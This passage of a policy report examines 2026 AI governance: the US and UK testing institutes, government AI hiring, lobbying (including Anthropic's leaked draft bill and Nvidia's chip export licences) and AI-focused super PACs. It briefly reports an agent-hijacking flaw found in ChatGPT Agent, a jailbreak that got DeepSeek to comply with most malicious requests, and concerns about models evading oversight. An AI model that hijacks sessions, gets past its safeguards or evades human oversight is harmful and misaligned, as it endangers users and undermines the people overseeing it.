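The change was smaller than the announcement suggested. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie argued that the core mission would continue under the new name. CAISI kept testing American models and working with AISI, but its stated priorities shifted towards competition. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI. They included the spread of American AI at home and abroad, rivalry with China, and the protection of American AI from adversaries, but not loss of control.

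By November 2026 NIST was calling it CAISSI. The extra letter presumably comes from Trump's order to say "super intelligence".

Like AISI, the centre tests American models by agreement. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. While testing ChatGPT Agent in 2025, CAISI's staff found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

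CAISI does not need anyone's permission to test Chinese models with published weights. It evaluated several models from DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2025 and 2026. In the first of these studies, a common trick for getting around safeguards made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The drawback is that these models are already public when CAISI tests them.

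CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI products before the government adopts them. Because companies want federal contracts, this may give the centre some influence it lacks as a scientific adviser.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished the hiring process. Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and then a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, after three months in the job. The next day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Chris Fall Steps Down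 as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily while continuing to run NIST.

Order 14409 also gave the National Security Agency the most sensitive job, deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking. The NSA has more money and secret knowledge than CAISI, but CAISI publishes much of its work, so outsiders can find mistakes in it.

CAISI's most useful work may therefore be on methods. In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" means how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. For example, researchers might randomly divide 100 novices into two groups of 50 and give both a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. If 10 people succeed in the group with only the internet, and 20 succeed in the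 group that also has the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Without a shared method, one developer could test experts, who hardly need help, another could test novices for only an afternoon, and both could report that their models were safe.

### Ways into government and what they pay

The simplest way to join the AI Security Institute (AISI) is to apply for a job. AISI's *Careers* describes a hiring process for technical posts with a CV and short statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas. Davies, for instance, is a 25-year-old American who came from Harvard. But some posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level.

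Governments can also bring in experts through secondment, in which an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed period and the person can then return to their old job. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and certain nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for an initial period of up to two years. AI companies cannot use it, which avoids a conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

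Fellowships suit people who have technical knowledge but no political experience. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, recruits specialists in AI and other new technologies, trains them and helps them find positions in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. The host office interviews candidates and decides whom to take, and the nonprofit generally pays the fellow. Some fellows stay on as permanent staff.

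People can also work directly for legislators. This can influence a law more than testing models does, because staff draft bills, brief members and negotiate details. A member of the US House of Representatives may employ at most 18 permanent staff to cover every subject, so one person who understands AI makes a big difference. In Britain, parliamentary committees hire specialist advisers for their inquiries, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology offers short fellowships to doctoral students.

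Government pays these people well by its own standards. Apart from its senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. That is not far below the £163,000 maximum the Cabinet Office offered a director of AI and innovation for the whole civil service, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*. AISI reaches this level by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary salary. It also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, which would be about £21,000 a year if base pay made up half of the £145,000. The regular US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, almost the same as AISI's maximum.

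AI companies pay far more. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salaries. An AISI researcher on the highest regular pay would need nearly eight years to earn that much. According to the New York Times, many at AISI have turned down multimillion-dollar offers for what some call a "tour of duty".

Governments could not close this gap without paying researchers many times what they pay a prime minister. They can offer influence, secret information and early access to several companies' models, which no single company can match. That seems enough to recruit good people, but perhaps not to keep them long. AISI's careers page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave up that post and her full-time job as the prime minister's AI adviser in September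 2026 for personal reasons, but stayed at AISI as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### The revolving door and the donors

People who move between companies and government may favour a past or future employer. Sunak, who founded AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The committee that reviewed jobs taken by former ministers noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors as prime minister. It advised him not to lobby the government for Anthropic until two years after he left office. He promised to give his pay to charity. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, also joined Anthropic after she left.

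Nobody has shown that either of them did the company a favour while in office. The more common problem is probably that a tester who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may hesitate to write a harsh report about its model, even if nobody asks for leniency.

A complete ban on such moves would make the tests worse, because hardly anyone learns to break into frontier models without working at a developer or with one. Narrower rules can handle the clearest conflicts. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. He gave up a large gain, as Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have tested would also help, but someone earning £145,000 might want compensation for months without work. On 17 November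 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of the British rules on jobs after government and recommended ways to modernize them.

A different concern with fellowships is that donors may pay for people who share their views. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon's fellows were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies, and that most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, worries about catastrophic AI risk and had invested in Anthropic. Critics thought the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms such as discrimination, and towards far-off dangers and licensing rules that would suit the biggest companies.

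Horizon replied that its funders have no say in choosing or placing fellows. The host office picks its fellow and can ignore the fellow's advice. In December 2023 Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association, so safety donors are not the only funders.

These replies address the charge that donors give fellows orders, but donors can have influence without doing so. If a programme mostly attracts people who already fear an AI catastrophe, legislators will hear that view often, however independent each fellow is. Publishing each fellow's funders helps, and so does having several programmes with different backers. Congress could solve most of the problem by paying for its own experts. It funded an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it ended the funding to save about $20 million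 a year.

### The promised bill and the Manchester Compact

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that keeping this promise would be good policy and good politics, because models such as Mythos have made the danger real. Labour won the election, but by early December 2026 neither Keir Starmer's government nor Burnham's had introduced a bill to do so.

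There are several likely reasons. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with Trump's administration. Britain also wants investment from American AI companies, and Burnham's priorities on taking office were living costs, regional government and social care. A bill would anger a few powerful companies at once, while voters would hardly notice if it worked.

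Pressure to act increased in September, when Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham in Parliament about the model that Anthropic had withheld. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also provide solutions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He had already given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table.

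In October the government offered less than the promised bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the wider rules around it, to deal with AI incidents and near misses. They would also look at protecting hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. Narayan told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but British law at the time did not require them to comply.

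On 30 November Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, as the centrepiece of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU. The compact would ask countries to disclose risks and incidents, allow independent safety checks and keep humans able to intervene, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

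This order is defensible. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, so a British law would apply to their developers only when they sold something in Britain. An agreement that both countries accepted would cover far more of the danger. Britain has also achieved something similar before. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report* and a network of public institutes.

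The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Any text that both Trump and Xi would accept may be too vague to require much of a developer. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain could pursue the G20 compact and pass its own law at the same time. The EU and California did not wait for the G20, and a British law on incident reports would give Burnham something to show other leaders. Putting the compact first lets him delay a quarrel with Washington, which may be part of its appeal.

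### What an adviser without powers can achieve

Suppose AISI's staff discover, a week before a model's planned release, that it gives reliable instructions for making a nerve agent. They tell the developer, which will most likely fix the problem because it doesn't want to arm terrorists or be blamed for doing so. If the company thinks the risk is exaggerated and refuses to wait, AISI cannot stop the release. Its staff can warn ministers, who can call the chief executive or ask Washington for help. The staff can also publish their findings, which might embarrass the company into a delay, but the company could then refuse AISI access to its next model.

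AISI therefore has a reason to be discreet. It shares a lot of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. This may well get more flaws fixed, but the public then cannot tell when a company has ignored a warning.

An adviser has more influence over its own government. On 15 April 2026, two days after AISI published its results on Mythos, two ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI and hacking. They told firms to improve their defences and cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model (Wiggin, *Government publishes open letter to businesses*). According to Quinn, they also cited an AISI estimate that AI's hacking ability was doubling every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year. Without AISI, the ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's description of its own product.

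The government has also used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Two pilot projects found and helped to fix more than 1,000 possible flaws. For this defensive work, the government needs people who understand the models and bought or borrowed access to them, but it doesn't need power over the companies that make them.

AISI has influenced other governments too. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The New York Times noticed some similarities between AISI's approach and the vetting rules that the Trump administration was considering in May.

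On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham their bluntest public warning so far. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. They added, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would work on more capable models. Downing Street published the letter the next day, and Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact that afternoon. The letter did not, however, oblige any developer to change its plans.

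## How AI companies lobby: a leaked bill and chip sales to China

Britain's AI Security Institute has the job of advising ministers. AI companies also pay their own people to advise politicians in Washington, usually to get a particular result. Lobbying means trying directly to persuade legislators or officials to adopt, change or drop a policy. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that one federal lobbyist in four now works on AI.

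### What lobbyists do

Lobbyists spend much of their time with people who already agree with them. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help friendly legislators by doing work their small staffs have no time for. An aide with a week to write an AI bill needs definitions, thresholds and cost estimates, and a company can send all three the same afternoon. This saves the aide weeks of work but lets the company choose the definitions.

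Lobbyists sometimes need to change only one clause of a bill. Issue One is a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) accuses Meta of working behind the scenes to add a clause to a child safety bill. The clause would have protected the industry from lawsuits over child safety and privacy.

Lobbyists also meet the officials who apply the laws. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbyists often present such meetings as lessons about a fast-moving technology. Academics quoted by Sludge think this gives lobbyists an advantage over impartial policy groups.

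Companies also lobby less directly by funding university research and think tanks, whose experts may later testify or advise on a bill. They also pay trade groups, which can oppose a popular bill so that no single company has to do so publicly. Two such groups, TechNet and NetChoice, together spent $500,000 on federal lobbying in the same quarter.

### What the companies report spending

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes companies report their federal lobbying every three months. The table gives Issue One's figures for April to June 2026. The subjects come from Axios' report on that quarter and, for Google and Nvidia, from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), which covers January to March.

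| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | Child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | Child safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

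Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86. The six companies, including Microsoft, had 324 in total, or about three for every five members of Congress. Thirty-one of these lobbyists worked for more than one of the six.

These figures are inexact. Axios reports only $3.57 million for Google in the same quarter, perhaps because the two counts treat subsidiaries or outside lobbying firms differently. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own total is supposed to include what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts some money twice.

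OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same period, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Eleven big technology companies spent more than $105 million on lobbying in 2025, only about 2% of the $5.33 billion that all organizations reported. Some of the money spent on AI policy comes from the industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants strong copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government. The growth in AI companies' lobbying is more striking than the amount, since four years ago Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

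### What the reports leave out

A federal lobbying report lists subjects, bills and the agencies contacted, but not the officials the lobbyists met or the company's position. Readers can learn that Nvidia lobbied on export controls, but not what it asked for. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register, which exempts most chief executives. The reports also omit lobbying in state capitals, grants to researchers and most advertising.

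Some of the most valuable access does not appear in lobbying records. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have seats on a White House advisory council on AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes how AI companies joined other businesses in giving millions of dollars to Donald Trump's inauguration, gifts that count as donations rather than lobbying.

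Companies do not have to disclose the draft laws they send to Congress either. The public saw Anthropic's only because somebody leaked it.

### What Anthropic's draft would have done

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill on frontier models that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft was real. A spokesperson described it as a version of the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals Anthropic had been promoting since June, and called the policies "sensible", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

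Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. BagheeraAltered (2026) explains in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* that a federal judge would make the decision.

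The two numbers come from SB 53, where they define the risks a developer must plan for, but in Anthropic's draft they limit when the government may act.

The main bill before Congress at the time was the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which the draft resembled in outline:

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checkers | Need a government licence | Only need to register |
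| Who can stop a dangerous model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge |
| State laws overridden | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models | Some laws on disclosure and incident reports |

Suppose an evaluator concludes at noon on 1 March that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If the evaluator considers the danger imminent, the Commerce Department must be told by noon on 4 March. The department then has to convince a judge, which need not take long because American courts can issue temporary orders within a day or two in an emergency.

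The word "imminent" is the bigger obstacle. A model may be able to explain how to grow a pathogen years before anybody tries it, and the developer's lawyers would argue that no attack is imminent until the government can identify an attacker. The government also could not block a model expected to kill 40 people unless the model threatened a billion dollars of damage as well.

### The backlash and the company's answer

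Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, even though it would create a new power to do so. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take models offline, without needing a judge. If courts treated the bill's procedure as the only proper way to stop a model, officials would lose some of the power they had used in June. Hashim also feared that a weak law would prevent a stronger one.

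Like Illinois's audit law, the rule about evaluators' pay doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict evaluator with a more lenient one the next year.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", partly because the draft came from Anthropic. The company has long justified building frontier models by arguing that a leading developer gets access to policymakers in Washington and can press them for adequate rules. In this case it had that access but asked for less than legislators from both parties had already proposed.

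Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the following days. He wrote that policymakers had asked how the framework would look as a bill, and that the company had shared a draft with a few offices already working on the subject. He said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some ideas, such as Dario Amodei's on pacing AI development, were too new to put into legal language. Anthropic also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

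The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was not satisfied with Cimino's reply. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that when a company circulates a bill, people assume it is asking for what is in it, so the text becomes an anchor for the negotiations even if the company would privately like more. This is the stronger argument, because Cimino's reply explains why good ideas were missing but not why the draft made it so hard to block a model.

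A better defence of the draft than Cimino's is that an official who can shut down a product with a letter can also do it to punish a company the president dislikes, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after June. A judge offers some protection against that. But a law could let officials suspend a model immediately and require a court to review the order within, say, a week. This would protect the company without leaving the public exposed in the meantime.

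Ten days after the leak, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Investors would presumably prefer a high bar for taking products off the market. This makes the suspicion that the share sale shaped the bill harder to dismiss, but does not prove it.

### How an export licence works

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, lobbies over the export licences that the US government already requires for some chip sales. American law lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security control exports that could harm national security. The bureau sets technical limits, such as a maximum processing performance. If a chip exceeds them, the exporter needs a licence to sell it to certain countries and customers. The bureau consults the departments of defence, state and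 energy on an application, then approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions.

Officials review export license applications for some goods with a presumption of denial, and for others case by case. Moving a product from presumed denial to case-by-case review can open a market. A chip company can therefore lobby over the technical limits, the presumption or a single application, none of which requires a vote in Congress.

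The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions of its chips that stayed within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another slower chip, the H20.

### What changed for Nvidia in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In return, Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue. Describing the bargain, Trump said, "I want you to pay us as a country something", according to Good Morning America. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for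 licence applications.

Nvidia gained little from it at first because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. In November, Nvidia described its data-centre chip sales to China as essentially nil and expected no change in the next quarter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Its newest generation of chips, Blackwell, remained banned there.

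On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure used in the export rules. This time the government would take 25%. In January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, the buyers could not use them for military purposes, and the company could send China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers. Because the chips entered the United States for testing, the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoided the ban on taxing exports.

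At the same time, Nvidia was fighting the GAIN AI Act in Congress, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included this provision in the version of the annual defence bill it passed in October 2025. Huang visited Washington in early December and argued that the provision would hurt the country, and the final bill left it out.

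In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales, much as it can with arms sales. Nvidia could keep its licences despite the vote because it needed only the administration's consent. Axios found that Nvidia and its rival AMD were still lobbying on export rules in the first quarter of 2026.

Huang argues that Chinese developers will get chips from somebody. If they buy American ones, they stay dependent on American technology and help pay for Nvidia's research, whereas a ban leaves a vast market to Huawei. Opponents argue that a shortage of computing power is one of the few things holding Chinese developers back. More H200s would help them train more dangerous models, which China's filing tests are not designed to catch, and could help China's army. Both sides can cite the fact that China's government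 did not want its companies to rely on the H20, which suggests both that Beijing fears dependence, as Huang says, and that it will not allow the dependence to last.

Trump might have released the H20 chips even without Nvidia's lobbying, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to trade talks with China over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. But the lobbying cost Nvidia little compared with what it stood to gain. Its federal lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025, to almost $5 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. If that spending raised the chance of avoiding another $4.5 billion loss by one percentage point, it was worth $45 million, nine times its cost. Huang's own visits probably mattered more than the registered lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109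 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the industry's method as record spending combined with frequent visits and flattery.

### The agency that has to enforce the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $191 million for 2025, which Congress raised to $235 million for 2026. Nvidia took in $57 billion in the three months to October 2025, or about the bureau's 2026 budget every nine hours. The bureau's budget has to cover export controls on many goods besides chips, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

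Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The bureau then had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which much of the smuggling ran. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diverted chips. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

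Legal sales reduce the incentive to smuggle H200s, but someone must then check that the buyer of each licensed shipment is not supplying the Chinese military, so enforcement does not necessarily become easier. How strict the rule is in practice depends partly on the enforcement budget, which gets much less attention than the rule.

### Does lobbying buy policy?

The Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they have paid for. Political scientists have found good evidence that money buys access to policymakers, but much weaker evidence that it buys results.

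Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran a randomized trial of whether donations help people meet senior congressional officials, published as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned whether the request described them as donors or only as constituents. A member of Congress or chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases where the office knew about the donations, against 2.4% where it did not. Because of the random assignment, the gap is hard to explain by anything other than that knowledge, although the percentages represent only a handful of meetings. The trial measured access to officials, not what legislators did afterwards.

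Clients also pay lobbyists for their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying for the connection.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) is the best-known evidence that money matters less in lobbying than people think. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues randomly selected 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for up to four years. The side with more money did not reliably win. One reason was that rich and poor groups often fought on the same side. Another was that policy did not change on about 60% of the issues, so whoever defended the existing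 policy usually won.

AI policy mostly fits this pattern. Companies failed to get a moratorium on state laws, and their critics failed to get a federal regulator. Nvidia is the exception, probably because the president could change the rules it faced on his own. But Baumgartner and colleagues studied issues on which someone was already lobbying, so their findings don't cover cases where a company keeps an issue from coming up at all, which may be its greatest success.

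The interviews by Wei and colleagues with 17 experts covered that kind of influence. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, 10 named influence over academics, and nine named the management of information, which includes what companies choose to tell officials. These counts reflect what experts worry about and do not measure how often companies use each channel. Lobbying records cannot settle that question either, because they contain almost nothing about agenda-setting.

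### Do companies ask for rules to shut out rivals?

George Stigler's respected theory of regulation supports the suspicion that AI companies seek rules to keep newcomers out, but a famous example offers little evidence for it. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models, and critics accused him of this motive. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licences as a barrier, it would probably not have dropped the idea just as competition got fiercer.

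Since then, most of the lobbying has been for fewer rules. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and much of the industry opposed New York's and Illinois's bills. The three state laws apply their strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so those duties burden the leading companies and spare small competitors. Even Anthropic's draft did not require developers or evaluators to hold a licence.

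The claim is better supported when the rivals are foreign. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to seek bans on some Chinese models, and described DeepSeek as state-controlled. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Tight controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, several of which give away models that are only months behind. American firms also use export rules against one another. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips.

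Amodei's security arguments could be right even if he stands to profit from limits on chip sales to China. His self-interest is a reason to check whether people who do not compete with Chinese developers make the same arguments. Many do, including most of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

### Does a safety-minded company lobby for the public?

Both sides can find support in Anthropic's record. It endorsed SB 53 when much of the industry opposed the bill, and it stayed out of the campaign against Illinois's audits. It also lobbies for export controls, even though it needs Nvidia's chips and Nvidia has invested in it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this is an exaggeration because Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI and asks for some rules.

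Critics reply that Anthropic supports rules it can easily accept. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the company's endorsement of SB 53 with its opposition to the much stronger SB 1047. This slightly overstates the difference, because Anthropic opposed the first version of SB 1047 in July 2024 but, after legislators made many of the changes it wanted, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Those changes had weakened the bill, however, so the episode still fits the critics' account fairly well.

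The leaked draft is harder to excuse. It could have overridden parts of SB 53, a law Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, and replaced them with a federal power that the government could seldom use. Legislators may also treat a safety-minded company's request as the most that is reasonable, so if Anthropic asks for little, a senator who wants more can look like an extremist. An identical draft from Meta would not have had that effect.

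A modest bill that passes would protect people better than a strict one that fails in the Senate. Anthropic may have been guessing at what 60 senators would accept, but it could have made that argument openly. It published its framework in June, but outsiders could not criticize the legal text until the leak, and Anthropic promised to change the text within four days of seeing their criticism. Companies could get the same scrutiny without a leak by publishing each draft on the day they send it to Congress.

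## The 2026 US elections: money spent for and against AI rules

Election money can affect which politicians lobbyists have to work with. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Super PACs focused on AI spent about $79 million on these races, including the primaries. Some of these groups wanted fewer AI rules and others wanted more.

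### How the money reaches a race

In 2026 a person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election, and companies could not give to candidates at all. A super PAC can take unlimited donations from people, companies and unions and spend the money on ads for or against a candidate, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two 2010 court rulings made this possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot limit what corporations spend independently on elections. An appeals court then struck down the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently.

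Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. "Social welfare" nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, generally do not have to name theirs, and they may take part in elections if that is not their main purpose. They can also give to super PACs, which then report the nonprofit as the donor, so the people who funded it stay anonymous. Critics call money from these undisclosed donors "dark money".

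The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies and wealthy individuals gave to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms, over twice what the super PACs spent on federal races. Some of the rest went into state elections, which *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes as a second front, and some was still unspent afterwards.

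### What the cryptocurrency industry did in 2024

Interest groups traditionally donate to get their calls answered. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs are closing in on the almonds* describes a hypothetical legislator who takes a trade group's call first because it once gave $3,295. The legislator risks little by ignoring the group's advice afterward.

The cryptocurrency industry also used its election spending as a threat to legislators. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs spent $132.9 million across 67 seats in 2024. They put $40.1 million into a single Senate race in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost his seat. Fairshake, the largest of these groups, took credit. Brown might well have lost anyway, since Trump won Ohio by 11 points that day, but if other legislators believed the money had defeated him, the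 industry could hope to influence them without spending more. The next year Congress passed the Genius Act, a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted.

AI investors had good reason to copy this, but many voters already disliked AI, whereas few had cared about cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency groups had also faced no opponent with comparable money, while the AI industry was divided and some of its money went to the investors' opponents.

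### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. The group says it supports regulation but that Congress should take the lead.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces $125 million of Leading the Future's funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI itself is not on that list. Leading the Future passed about $20 million each to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones. It also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware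 corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

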